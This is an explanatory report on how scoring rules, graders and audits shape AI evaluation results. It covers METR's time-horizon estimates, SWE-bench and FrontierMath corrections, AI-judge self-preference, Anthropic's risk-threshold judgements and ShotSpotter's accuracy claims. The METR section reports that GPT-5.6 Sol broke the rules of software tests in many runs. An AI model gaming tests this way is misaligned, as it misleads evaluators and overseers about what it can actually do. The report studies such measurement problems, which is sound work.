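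How results are rechecked matters too. New York's re-marking was one-sided and done within the schools themselves, whereas in Gujarat the colleges sampled from all of an auditor's readings. There is tentative evidence that the checks also influenced auditors elsewhere. When the colleges began to repeat measurements at factories under the old rules, audit firms with a recently checked client became more accurate at those factories too, although nobody had told them to expect checks there and their pay did not depend on the results.

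## AI test scores: how scoring rules and graders change the result

People who test AI models usually keep a transcript of every run, so they can score the same runs under several labelling rules and see how much the rule changes the result. METR did this in June 2026 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

### One set of runs, three scores

METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, from software tasks that take people from a few minutes to about a day. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) notes that the time horizon measures how long a person would need for the task, not how long the model runs.

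GPT-5.6 Sol broke the rules of the test in some runs, and METR calculated its time horizon under three ways of counting those runs.

| How the rule-breaking runs count | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (METR's standard rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | more than 270 hours | none given |

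The model and the runs are the same in every row, yet the last estimate is about 24 times the first. METR doesn't regard any of the three as a robust measurement. The interval of 5 to 40 hours covers chance variation under the standard rule but not the choice of rule, and both other estimates fall outside it.

Discarding the disputed runs can badly bias the result, even though it may look neutral. Suppose a model attempts a long task 20 times, solves it within the rules 8 times and breaks the rules the other 12 times. If it broke the rules only when it was stuck, its true success rate is 40%, but discarding those 12 runs raises the score to 100%. If it could have solved the task within the rules every time, its true rate is 100%, but counting the 12 runs as failures lowers the score to 40%. The transcripts don't show what the model would have done in those runs if it had followed the rules,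 so they can't establish which rate is closer to the truth.

Discarding runs also removes data on long tasks, where METR already has little. Only five of its 228 tasks take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*. That helps explain an upper limit of 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

All three estimates also count any rule-breaking run that METR missed as a success. METR caught more rule-breaking by this model than by any other public model it had tested on the same software, and it thinks the wording of the instructions can influence how often a model breaks the rules.

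METR, not OpenAI, chose the standard rule. It also published the results under the alternative rules, although OpenAI had the right to review the post first. A developer testing its own model could have published only the 71-hour result, with an accurate note that it had excluded invalid runs. Readers would not have known that the standard rule gives less than a sixth of that figure.

### OpenAI's audit of the problems its model failed

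METR had to judge whether a run was legitimate. In many other tests, software assigns the label, and people argue about whether the label is correct.

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the project's code and a description of a fault, and submits a change to the code, called a patch. Software then runs tests that should pass only if the patch fixes the fault, and others that check that the rest of the program still works. The model can't see the tests, and a task counts as solved only if the patch passes all of them.

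OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified in 2024, after software engineers had reviewed 1,699 candidate tasks and removed the faulty ones. By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI examined whether the models or the benchmark caused the remaining failures. It took the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked every flaw they reported.

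They judged at least 59.4% of the 138 to be flawed, or about 82 problems. In 49 of these, the tests required a detail that was not in the description. One test, for example, imports a function called "get_annotation", so a working patch that gives the function another name fails. In another 26, the tests checked for features that nobody had asked the model to add. The other seven had miscellaneous faults.

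This review was one-sided because the reviewers did not look at the 362 problems that o3 solved consistently. Tests that are too weak tend to show up among the problems that models solve, while tests that are too strict tend to show up among those they fail.

OpenAI has a good defence. The flaws were real, and anyone can check the published examples. *SWE-bench Verified*, a page by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, labels the benchmark "Flawed" and mentions an earlier estimate that 5–10% of the tasks contained errors. OpenAI also stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and advised other developers to do the same, rather than using the audit to raise its own score.

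OpenAI also published evidence that some of its own models' successes meant little. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, but in one of them its reasoning drew on release notes for a later version of the software, so it had evidently learned about the answer in training. The task was correctly labeled "solved", but the result was poor evidence of programming skill, as was Gemini 1.0 Ultra's higher score on HumanEval.

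### Outsiders who rechecked the successes

In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) generated stronger tests for about half of the 500 problems and applied them to patches from the 30 leading agents, which are models equipped with software tools. The new tests rejected 19.78% of the patches that had passed the old ones. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped to fifth place.

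Less thorough checks find fewer errors. SWE-bench normally runs only the test files that the original programmers changed when they fixed the bug. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) ran all the projects' own tests on patches from three tools and found that 7.8% of the patches that had passed were wrong. *UTBoost* (2025) added new tests, corrected the software that reads the test results, and found 169 patches that had wrongly passed, enough to change 11 of the 45 places on the leaderboard.

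These studies are also one-sided, but in the opposite direction, because they recheck only patches labelled as solved. Generated tests can also be too strict, in which case some of the rejected patches were correct.

Wrongly failed patches are probably rarer than wrongly passed ones, at least if the stronger tests are fair. The top agent in the study by Yu and colleagues lost 83 of its 394 solved problems under the stronger tests, and OpenAI found flawed tests in a similar number of problems, about 82. But a patch rejected by a flawed test may still have been wrong, and agents had passed some of the flawed tests anyway. An accurate score would need both corrections on the same model's patches.

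### Two later corrections

After dropping SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. The top score on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious based on their instructions, their tests and the models' attempts. AI agents supervised by a researcher then judged 200 of these to be broken, and a separate group of engineers judged 249 to be broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

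This review was more balanced because the reviewers also looked for tests that let incomplete work pass. The engineers chose this as the main fault in about 69 tasks, and the AI agents chose it in about 30. But the 445 tasks that the filter didn't flag were not reviewed further, so any faults it missed are still there. *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit of the whole set, rates 15–24% of the tasks as unsolvable. That is roughly consistent with OpenAI's figure, which also includes tasks that are too easy to pass.

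FrontierMath is a set of several hundred unpublished maths problems, made by Epoch AI with funding from OpenAI. Software compares the model's answer with the correct one, so the label seems beyond dispute as long as the answer key is right. Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024), in *FrontierMath*, reported that second reviews of a random sample had found errors in about one problem in 20. But in May 2026 an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) lists 135 problems corrected and 12 removed in June, together 42% of the original 350. The earlier check had avoided bias in the choice of problems by sampling at random, but its reviewers missed most of the errors.

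| Benchmark | Problems that got a close review | Did the review cover solved problems? | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 138 of 500 | Only those that o3 solved inconsistently | OpenAI stopped reporting scores |
| SWE-bench Pro | 286 of 731 | Yes, if the filter flagged them | OpenAI withdrew its recommendation |
| FrontierMath | Epoch AI reviewed all four tiers, first with AI and then with people | Apparently, but the changelog doesn't list them separately | Epoch AI corrected the problems and published new scores |

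Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that scores rose for all models, while the rankings stayed similar. Even a fair review would raise scores, because errors in the answer key cause correct answers to be marked wrong, so the rise does not by itself show that Epoch reviewed only the failures. A model could gain from an error only by giving the same wrong answer as the key, and the problems are designed to make a lucky match very unlikely.

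The correction doesn't fully explain every rise. The Innermost Loop's *Welcome to June 13, 2026* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 went from 35% to 73% on Tier 4, the hardest group of problems. Epoch had corrected 12 of the tier's 50 problems and removed seven. Even if GPT-5.5 had kept every earlier success and solved all 12 corrected problems, it would have reached only about 70%. The rest presumably comes from running the model again, perhaps with different settings.

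### Programmers who relabelled the passing code

A stricter test still checks only what its writers thought of. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR instead asked four maintainers, who look after the code in three of the SWE-bench projects, to review 296 AI-written patches for 95 problems and decide whether they would accept each one into the project. The patches came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. METR did not tell the maintainers whether a person or a model had written a patch.

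The maintainers' acceptance rate was on average 34.9 percentage points below the automated score. Part of that gap comes from the maintainers' inconsistency. METR also gave them 47 patches by human programmers that the projects had already accepted, and they accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. For example, if a model passes 60% of the tests and maintainers accept 25% of its patches, the adjusted rate is 25 / 0.68, or about 37%, and the gap shrinks from 35 points to 23. Across the five models, the adjusted gap was 24.2 points, with a standard error of 2.7.

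Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would not have accepted roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. They applied a different rule from the benchmark's, so a rejection doesn't by itself make a "solved" label wrong. Some patches didn't fix the fault or broke another part of the program, and those labels were wrong by the benchmark's own standard. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. A human programmer would usually get to revise such a patch after the review, while the models had one attempt, so METR doesn't claim that the models couldn't write acceptable code. Newer models might also do better.

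The main comparison assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. To check this, METR had them review 31 failing patches for 27 problems, and found that the tests had wrongly rejected a valid patch for only one problem. With so few problems, the true share could be anywhere from about 0.1% to 19%. Even the top of that range is far below OpenAI's 59.4%, but OpenAI had picked problems that its model found difficult, and it was looking for faults in the tests, which can be unfair even if the patch that failed them was also bad.

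### How an AI judge assigns a label

Maintainers are expensive, and software can't run a test on an essay or on medical advice. Developers therefore often use an AI judge, which usually works like this:

1. Someone writes a rubric, such as "the answer tells the patient to seek emergency care".
2. The tester puts the rubric, the question and the model's answer into a prompt, and instructs the judge to reply in a fixed form.
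3. The judge replies with a verdict or a score, which software turns into a label, using a cut-off if necessary.
4. People label a sample of the same answers, and the tester compares their labels with the judge's.

A judge can have a high rate of agreement with people and still make serious errors. Suppose people label 100 of 1,000 answers as harmful. The judge labels 80 as harmful, including 60 of those 100. They agree on these 60 and on 880 answers that both label safe, so the agreement rate is 94%, but the judge has missed 40 of the 100 harmful answers.

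Testers often report Cohen's kappa, which allows for the agreement that would arise by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two labellers who chose at random, but used "harmful" as often as these two did, would agree on 83.6% of the answers. Kappa is (0.94 − 0.836) / (1 − 0.836), or about 0.63. This is lower than the raw agreement of 94%, but it doesn't show which way the judge errs. To show that, the tester has to publish the share of harmful answers that the judge caught (60%) and the share of safe answers that it wrongly flagged (2.2%).

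### Do AI judges favour their own models?

When a developer uses its own model as the judge, readers may suspect that the judge will be lenient. Zheng and colleagues reported in 2023 that AI judges agreed well with people but showed signs of favouring longer answers and answers they had written themselves, according to *Who Judges Matters* (2026).

It is hard to measure how much an AI judge favours its own answers, because those answers may deserve high scores. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compares the judge's score for its own answer with an independent "gold" score for the same answer. Suppose a judge gives its own answers 8 out of 10 and everyone else's 6, and the gold score for its own answers is 7.5. The bias is half a point, not the full two-point gap.

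*Play Favorites* (2025) similarly accounted for answer quality, using a statistical model, and found that bias varied by judge. The GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own answers too high, two weaker Claude models showed almost no bias, and Llama 3 8B scored its own answers too low. The GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models from the same developer, so a company can't remove the bias just by having one of its models judge another.

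A model can also seem to favour its own answers because it can't solve the problem. It will probably give a wrong answer and judge other answers poorly, so it may be guessing when it picks its own wrong answer. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) compares such choices with a control group of matched answers and finds that the judge's uncertainty accounts for some of the self-preference that earlier studies reported.

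AI judges seem to favour their own answers somewhat even with detailed rubrics. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tested twelve judges and expressed this bias as a ratio, where 1 means no bias. One suggested cause is that models prefer text they find predictable, so the study looked separately at the most predictable answers. The ratio for these was still 1.48 on a set of programming problems but only 1.03 on a set of health questions. When the judges recognised a programming answer as their own, the ratio was 1.88.

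*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports the clearest null result on self-preference. Ten models each selected story requirements from a shared list, which removed writing style from the comparison, and then judged the selections. When the judges didn't know who had made a selection, they showed no preference for their own, and after adjustment for quality and strictness they leaned slightly against their own. Judges gave a selection a higher score when it was labelled as their own and a lower score when it was labelled as another model's, whether or not the label was true.

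That experiment is good evidence that believing an answer is its own changes the score a judge gives, because the experimenters controlled the labels. This effect would also explain the ratio of 1.88, though answers that a judge recognises may differ in other ways. The experiment is weaker evidence that hiding the author's name solves the problem, because it removed the style that a judge may still recognise in ordinary text.

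This kind of bias may change a score only slightly. Suppose 30% of every model's answers are truly bad, and a judge wrongly passes 10% of other models' bad answers but 15% of its own. Other models would score 73%, and the judge's own model 74.5%. That 1.5-point lead could decide first place on a close leaderboard, but it is far smaller than the gap between the tests and the maintainers.

### What a reader needs to recompute a score

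Software assigns some labels without judging the particular answer, by checking whether a number matches the key or a patch passes a test. People made the judgements earlier, when they wrote the key or the test, and each mistake affects every model that attempts the problem, though not always equally. The rankings hardly changed when Epoch corrected FrontierMath, but stronger tests reordered the SWE-bench leaderboard because some agents had produced more incorrect patches that looked right. A person, or an AI judge following someone's rubric, has to decide case by case whether a run broke the rules, an answer is harmful or code is good enough to use.

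A reader who disagrees with one of these judgements can recompute the score if the tester publishes the count for each outcome. Suppose a developer runs 1,000 tests, of which 600 end in an honest success, 250 in failure, 100 in rule-breaking and 50 in a crash. If rule-breaking and crashes both count as failures, the score is 60%. If the developer excludes both, it is 600 out of 850, or 70.6%. If it excludes the crashes and counts rule-breaking as success, the score is 73.7%. A reader who gets only one of these percentages can't work out the others.

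The list of excluded tasks matters for the same reason. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks and Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489, while Epoch uses 484. The excluded tasks did not run reliably on the testers' computers, which is a fair reason to leave them out. Later Anthropic releases used all 500. Epoch estimates that its own exclusions change scores very little. But if we know only the totals, a model that solved 75% of 477 tasks could have scored anywhere from 71.6% to 76.2% on the full set.

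A reader who wants to check the labels on individual runs needs the transcripts and the rule that the labeller applied, not just counts. If the labeller was an AI judge, the reader also needs the exact model, the prompt, the cut-off and a sample of answers that people have labelled, including some that the judge passed. The makers of a private benchmark can't publish all of this without revealing the problems. They can still publish each model's label on each numbered problem and a list of the problems they later corrected, so that anyone can check whether most of the corrections were to problems that models had failed.

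## AI developers' judgements about their own risk thresholds and research automation

Developers use test scores to help decide whether a model has reached a risk threshold, a label that is rarer and more consequential than the scores themselves. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi describes how Anthropic makes this decision. One team tests for specific capabilities, and a second critiques the first team's work. The result then goes to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. Anthropic also works with third parties, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, makes the final decision and, in thezvi's words, "decides whatever he wants".

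A low test score can show that a model hasn't reached a capability threshold, but a high score can't show that it has. For example, the threshold might be the ability to replace a junior researcher, and the test might be a set of programming tasks that would take such a person an afternoon. A model that solves 20% of the tasks clearly can't do the job. A model that solves 95% might be able to, but the job also involves choosing what to try, noticing when a result looks wrong and staying with one problem for weeks. Once a model scores close to the maximum, the test can no longer settle whether it has reached the threshold, and somebody has to judge from other evidence.

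By February 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, its models had reached the ceiling on most of its tests of autonomous work. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* explains that Anthropic based its decision mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff.

### Sixteen answers about Claude Opus 4.6

The most important question was whether the model could become a "drop-in" replacement for an entry-level Anthropic researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools and scaffolding (the software that lets a model run programs and carry out long tasks). "Yes" was the unfavourable label because it would have pointed towards ASL-4, a level in Anthropic's policy that calls for stronger safeguards.

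Eleven of the 16 participants chose the lowest answer on the form, "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Anthropic messaged the other five directly to clarify what they had meant. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 stated that they had been forecasting an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Anthropic's Risk Report then stated that none of the participants believed that Opus 4.6 met the threshold.

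That wasn't quite true, because one of the five never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". That may be right, but it doesn't mean the person's answer to this question was no. In its original review, METR objected that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one. An accurate summary would have been that 15 people put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and one did not answer.

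Nobody followed up with the eleven who had said "unlikely", so the follow-up could only move the count in one direction. Some of the eleven might have had a harder threshold in mind, or become more optimistic about the model on reflection. METR also worried that people might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than on a form. It classed this as a minor issue, and nothing in the summaries of the exchanges that Anthropic had given it suggested strong pressure.

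METR considered the lowest answer option, "unlikely", a more serious fault. Someone who put the chance at 2% and someone who put it at 45% would both have ticked it. All 16 people could have ticked it while believing that the model had an almost even chance of being able to replace a colleague by the summer. Anthropic was trying to show that the risk of a catastrophe was very low, which no pattern of answers to this question could have shown. METR suggested adding an option such as "very unlikely (<1%)", or letting people write in any percentage.

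The wording may also have encouraged reassuring answers. The survey had "ASL 4" in its title, and its introduction said that it was one of the main inputs for ruling that level in or out. The key question appeared under a heading about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". Staff who knew which answer would trigger stronger safeguards, and which answer the survey's designers expected, might have leaned towards the expected one without noticing. The question also asked only about modest improvements to the scaffolding, but Anthropic left out the word "modest" in its published description, which makes the result sound slightly stronger than it was.

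Sixteen people is a small sample. If the 15 who eventually answered were a random sample of comparable staff, up to 18% of those staff could have disagreed with them, at 95% confidence. A larger survey would reduce only this sampling error. If everyone at the company misjudges the model in the same way, surveying 500 of them would give the same wrong answer with a smaller margin of error. METR therefore treated the sample size as a minor issue and gave more weight to its doubt that people can estimate AI's effect on their own work at all.

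### Was the label wrong?

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low, but it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in the Risk Report. Anthropic privately showed METR additional evidence that made a high risk less likely, including examples of the model's mistakes and an analysis of how staff used it. METR still needed evidence from outside the company, which came from its own tests and from months of public use without a credible report that the model had automated a dangerous field of research.

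Some of that outside evidence, such as months of uneventful public use, was available by April but not in February, when Anthropic made its decision. The label seems to have been right, but the survey was still a poor reason for choosing it.

The evidence supports honest error or biased judgement more than falsification. Anthropic disclosed that five people had first given other answers, gave METR the questions, and told it about the missing response. It also allowed METR to publish the criticism, although it could have vetoed the review. METR expected Anthropic to correct the two descriptions and prepared an updated review on that assumption.

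METR also objected to the threshold itself. Anthropic had argued that the risk was low because the model could not fully automate research. But progress could still speed up enormously if AI systems did all the programming, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people only chose the direction. A developer could correctly label such a model "not fully automating research" and miss the danger the threshold was meant to detect.

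### What staff say about AI's help

Staff may overestimate how much AI helps them, which would make the survey's results too alarming, whereas biased wording would have made them too reassuring. Respondents to a survey by METR (2026) estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR suspects this is because they knew of earlier research in which people's perceived gains from AI differed from their actual gains. An early look at people's public output also suggested that the highest estimates were too high.

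An employee who feels twice as productive may therefore overestimate what the model can do alone. In the Opus 4.6 survey, this tendency and the leading wording would have biased the answers in opposite directions, and the 16 answers don't show which effect was stronger.

### An index of research automation

In September 2026, Anthropic published a measure that relied on work records instead of opinions. It reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*, Anthropic examined internal records, including Slack messages and other documents, and rated the work on a scale that Epoch AI had developed. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5. The upper levels are:

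- AL3, "collaborates": AI can do large portions of a task under close human direction.
- AL4, "leads": AI can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.
- AL5: AI identifies a problem, works out what to do, builds and tests a solution and deploys it, all without human involvement.

Anthropic found no AL5 work in any area it measured. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or AL4. Claude led 26% of the work, which was at AL4, so at least 64% was at AL3. Ghaffary's Bloomberg report, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, describes the 90% as the share of work on which Claude "collaborates", but that figure also includes the work Claude leads.

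The headline figure depends on how raters distinguish "large portions" of a task from "most" of it, and "close direction" from supervision, and reasonable people could disagree about many tasks. If a slightly more generous rater moved a tenth of the AL3 work up to AL4, the index would rise from 26% to about 32%. Differences in rating could easily produce a change of that size, but they would have to be much larger to produce a rise from under 1% to 26%. That rise is good evidence that Claude's role grew, provided that Anthropic rated both months in the same way and the records were equally complete. The records may not have been, since an AI agent tends to leave a fuller written record than a person who solves a problem at a whiteboard.

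A share of work also depends on the unit used to measure it. If a team finishes 100 tasks in a month, and Claude leads 26 that take an hour each while people lead 74 that take ten hours each, Claude leads 26% of the tasks but only about 3% of the hours. To compare the index with another company's, a reader needs to know how each company divided its work into tasks and weighted them.

Anthropic built the index from its own records, so these labels are self-assigned. Outsiders could test them by rating a sample of the same records without seeing Anthropic's ratings. The sample would have to include work at every level, because checking only the AL4 cases would miss any work that Anthropic had rated too low.

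It is hard to say whether Anthropic would rather the figure be too high or too low. Teachers marking Regents exams wanted their students to pass, so everyone knew to check for inflated scores. A high automation figure could impress investors and customers, because it suggests that Anthropic's product works and will improve faster than its rivals' products. It could also alarm regulators and the public. Five days before Anthropic released the index, Amodei had published an essay calling for AI companies to slow down, and a high figure supported his argument. Anthropic presented the index as information that the public needed "as the world considers slowing the pace" of AI development. People inside the company may differ on whether they want a high or a low figure.

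### From "not reached" to "met" in three months

By the summer of 2026, Anthropic had a threshold based on the pace of progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises the version that took effect in July. Anthropic reaches the threshold when it observes or expects two things:

1. Its models' capabilities are improving twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research.
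2. The acceleration is plausibly due to AI doing the research, not to more computing power or other inputs.

The label has practical consequences. By the time it reaches this point, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring all of its own AI development, according to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems).

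In its August Risk Report, Anthropic judged that it had not reached the threshold. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), the company acknowledged that AI was making its research significantly faster but did not yet believe that the work was going twice as fast as it would without AI. That comparison differs from the first condition in the policy, which compares today's pace with an earlier one. The two results would differ if, for example, research without AI had become harder since then.

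METR then spent about 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. The central measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. METR found that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The threshold of 2 lies inside that interval, so the measurement can't show which label is right. Also drawing on other evidence, METR judged overall that capabilities on well-specified tasks were improving about twice as fast as before, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. Its researchers disagreed on some points, as NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* noted.

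The choice of models also affected the result. An earlier estimate in one of Anthropic's system cards was about 1.7, and the ratio rose to 1.9 when the calculation included newer models that Anthropic used internally but had not released. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* points out that someone who looked only at public models could argue that there had been one jump and no lasting change in pace. Even outsiders who accept the threshold's definition can't apply it properly without the developer's data.

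The second condition can also be read in two ways. Rodriguez reports METR's best guess that about 80% of the speed-up came from Anthropic's use of its own AI. If the pace doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times its old level. Anthropic meets the condition if AI only has to be a plausible main cause of the doubling, but not if AI has to produce a doubling by itself. Cotra's summary fits the first reading better.

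Staff using the most capable internal model gave a much higher number, reporting that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. A few months earlier, users of Claude Mythos 5 had reported about half that. These numbers came from informal Slack polls and interviews and may well be inflated, but they are compatible with a doubling in the pace of progress. If 55% of the work that determines the pace went 12 times faster and the rest went no faster, the whole would take about half as long, so an employee's estimate can be accurate for a task and still be weak evidence about whether the threshold has been met.

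The label changed quickly in the autumn.

| Date in 2026 | Where the judgement appeared | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-August | Anthropic's Risk Report | Threshold not reached |
| Early November | Anthropic's amended share prospectus | Anthropic "may imminently meet" it |
| 5 November | METR's review of the August report | Anthropic's mid-July models had plausibly crossed it already |
| 9 November | Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model has not met it, but the assessment is uncertain |
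| 10 November | Second amendment to the prospectus | Anthropic has met it |

METR agreed with Anthropic in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from the July models had been low. The two disagreed only about the threshold, which Anthropic had designed as an early warning, so a developer could cross it while the danger was still small. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version, went further and concluded that Anthropic had already crossed it.

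Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains how the apparently contradictory judgements of 9 and 10 November can both be true. The system card is about one model, while the prospectus is about the company, and Anthropic based the decision in the prospectus on the progress it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. The policy allows this because the threshold covers expected as well as observed progress. But a reader who saw only one of the two documents could misunderstand Anthropic's position.

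### Severe labels and precaution

Anthropic has also made some of its own ratings more severe. In August it raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). It also retroactively revised a rating for known types of chemical and biological weapons, admitting that the earlier one had been too favourable, after discovering an eleven-month gap in a classifier, a program that screens for dangerous content. It kept its rating for automated research at "low" but expressed less confidence in it, partly because its models had reached the ceiling on its best tests.

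These cases are evidence that developers don't always choose the convenient label, but they don't show that the new labels are accurate. A developer may sensibly choose a severe label that it thinks is probably wrong. For example, a developer might think there is a 20% chance that its model has crossed a threshold. Extra safeguards would cost $10 million, and going without them would cause $100 million of harm if the model has crossed the threshold. The expected harm of going without them is $20 million, so the developer should add the safeguards even though the model probably hasn't crossed the threshold. It could then reasonably announce that it is treating the threshold as met, but the announcement would not be its best estimate of what the model can do.

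A severe label such as "met" is therefore ambiguous. It may mean either that the developer has found the capability or that it can no longer rule it out, whereas "not met" should mean that it has good evidence against the capability. Developers could remove much of this ambiguity by publishing the probability behind each decision. Outsiders could then also check over several years whether, for example, events given a 20% probability happened about 20% of the time.

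A severe label can also serve the developer's interests. Anthropic announced in a prospectus that it had met the threshold, shortly before it planned to sell shares to the public. Investors can sue a company that leaves a serious risk out of its prospectus, so companies have a strong reason to disclose such risks. Anthropic also told investors in the disclosure that it expected its technology to improve at twice the old pace.

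The announcement came five days after METR published its findings from scrutiny that Anthropic had arranged. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its Responsible Scaling Officer, responded to METR on the day of publication, in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and wrote that Anthropic had started the process earlier in the year because it expected progress to keep accelerating. He also promised a report on where the company stood against its own policy. METR's findings may have hastened the announcement, but Anthropic may already have been moving towards the severe label, and METR's influence can't be determined from the dates alone.

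## Alerts, crashes and incidents from AI systems in use

Only people with access to Anthropic's internal data could properly dispute its threshold decision. But once an AI system is in use, outsiders can see some of its failures themselves, and their records may differ greatly from the operator's.

ShotSpotter uses microphones around a neighbourhood to detect gunfire. Software discards sounds that are obviously not gunshots and locates the source of the rest. An employee then listens to each remaining recording and, usually within a minute, either dismisses it or alerts the police. The company that runs it, SoundThinking (2026), reports that it published 200,876 alerts in 2025. At that volume, each percentage point of false alerts would send the police out about 2,000 times a year when nobody had fired a gun.

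### How ShotSpotter arrived at 97%

ShotSpotter has claimed an accuracy rate of 97% and a false positive rate of 0.5%, a false positive being an alert for gunfire that never happened. Both figures depend on complaints from the police. Edgeworth Analytics' *Independent Audit of the ShotSpotter Accuracy* (2022), which ShotSpotter commissioned, describes the procedure:

1. ShotSpotter sends an alert, and the police respond.
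2. If the police think the alert was wrong, or learn of a shooting that produced no alert, they can report a possible error.
3. ShotSpotter's own staff review the report and decide whether there was an error.
4. The company counts the confirmed errors and treats every other alert as correct.

A ShotSpotter alert therefore counts as false only if the police complain and the company agrees. If officers search a street, find nothing and leave without telling the company, the alert counts as correctly detected gunfire.

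Edgeworth Analytics checked the company's arithmetic for 2019 to 2021, which put ShotSpotter's accuracy at 97.69% and false positives at 0.36%, with about 672,000 alerts published. About a sixth of the counted errors were false alerts. The rest were shots that the system had missed, dismissed or placed more than 25 metres from their true location. This procedure would be expected to produce that imbalance even if false alerts were common, because police who find nothing after an alert can't tell whether it was false or the gunman had left, whereas they know the system missed something if they find a wounded person and have no alert.

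Edgeworth Analytics considered whether some clients were failing to report possible errors. It removed the 10% of clients that reported the fewest, and accuracy for 2019 fell only from 97.39% to 96.65%. This rules out underreporting by a few clients as the explanation for the high figure. But the test only compares clients with one another, so it can't detect underreporting common to all of them.

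Matthews, Murray and Dean (2022) made this objection, arguing that customers' error reports are no replacement for rigorous testing under realistic conditions. Campaign Zero, which campaigns against the technology, pointed out that Chicago had reported no false positives for six months in 2021. In its SoundThinking's *Response to Campaign Zero Claims* (2024), the company replied that police departments normally report errors instead of confirming alerts. It added that they have a financial reason to complain, because its contracts guarantee 90% accuracy and fees go down if it falls short. It gives the error rate in those contracts as:

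(false positives + false negatives) / (alerts + false negatives)

That would be a reasonable incentive if officers knew which alerts were false. In New York, however, the contract doesn't count false positives at all. According to the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department’s Oversight*, published in 2024, the performance rate there is:

alerts / (alerts + missed shootings + shootings wrongly dismissed)

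Under this formula, a false alert improves the score. In Manhattan in February 2022, ShotSpotter sent 105 alerts, missed 25 shootings and wrongly dismissed five, which gave it a score of 78%. It could have reached the 90% target by sending 165 more alerts about fireworks. The Comptroller criticised the formula but did not show that the company had taken advantage of it.

### What the police found when they arrived

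*The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (Chicago Office of Inspector General, 2021) examined 50,176 alerts from January 2020 to May 2021. Police recorded a crime that probably involved a gun in 4,556 cases, which is 9.1% of all the alerts, or 10.9% of the 41,830 with a recorded outcome.

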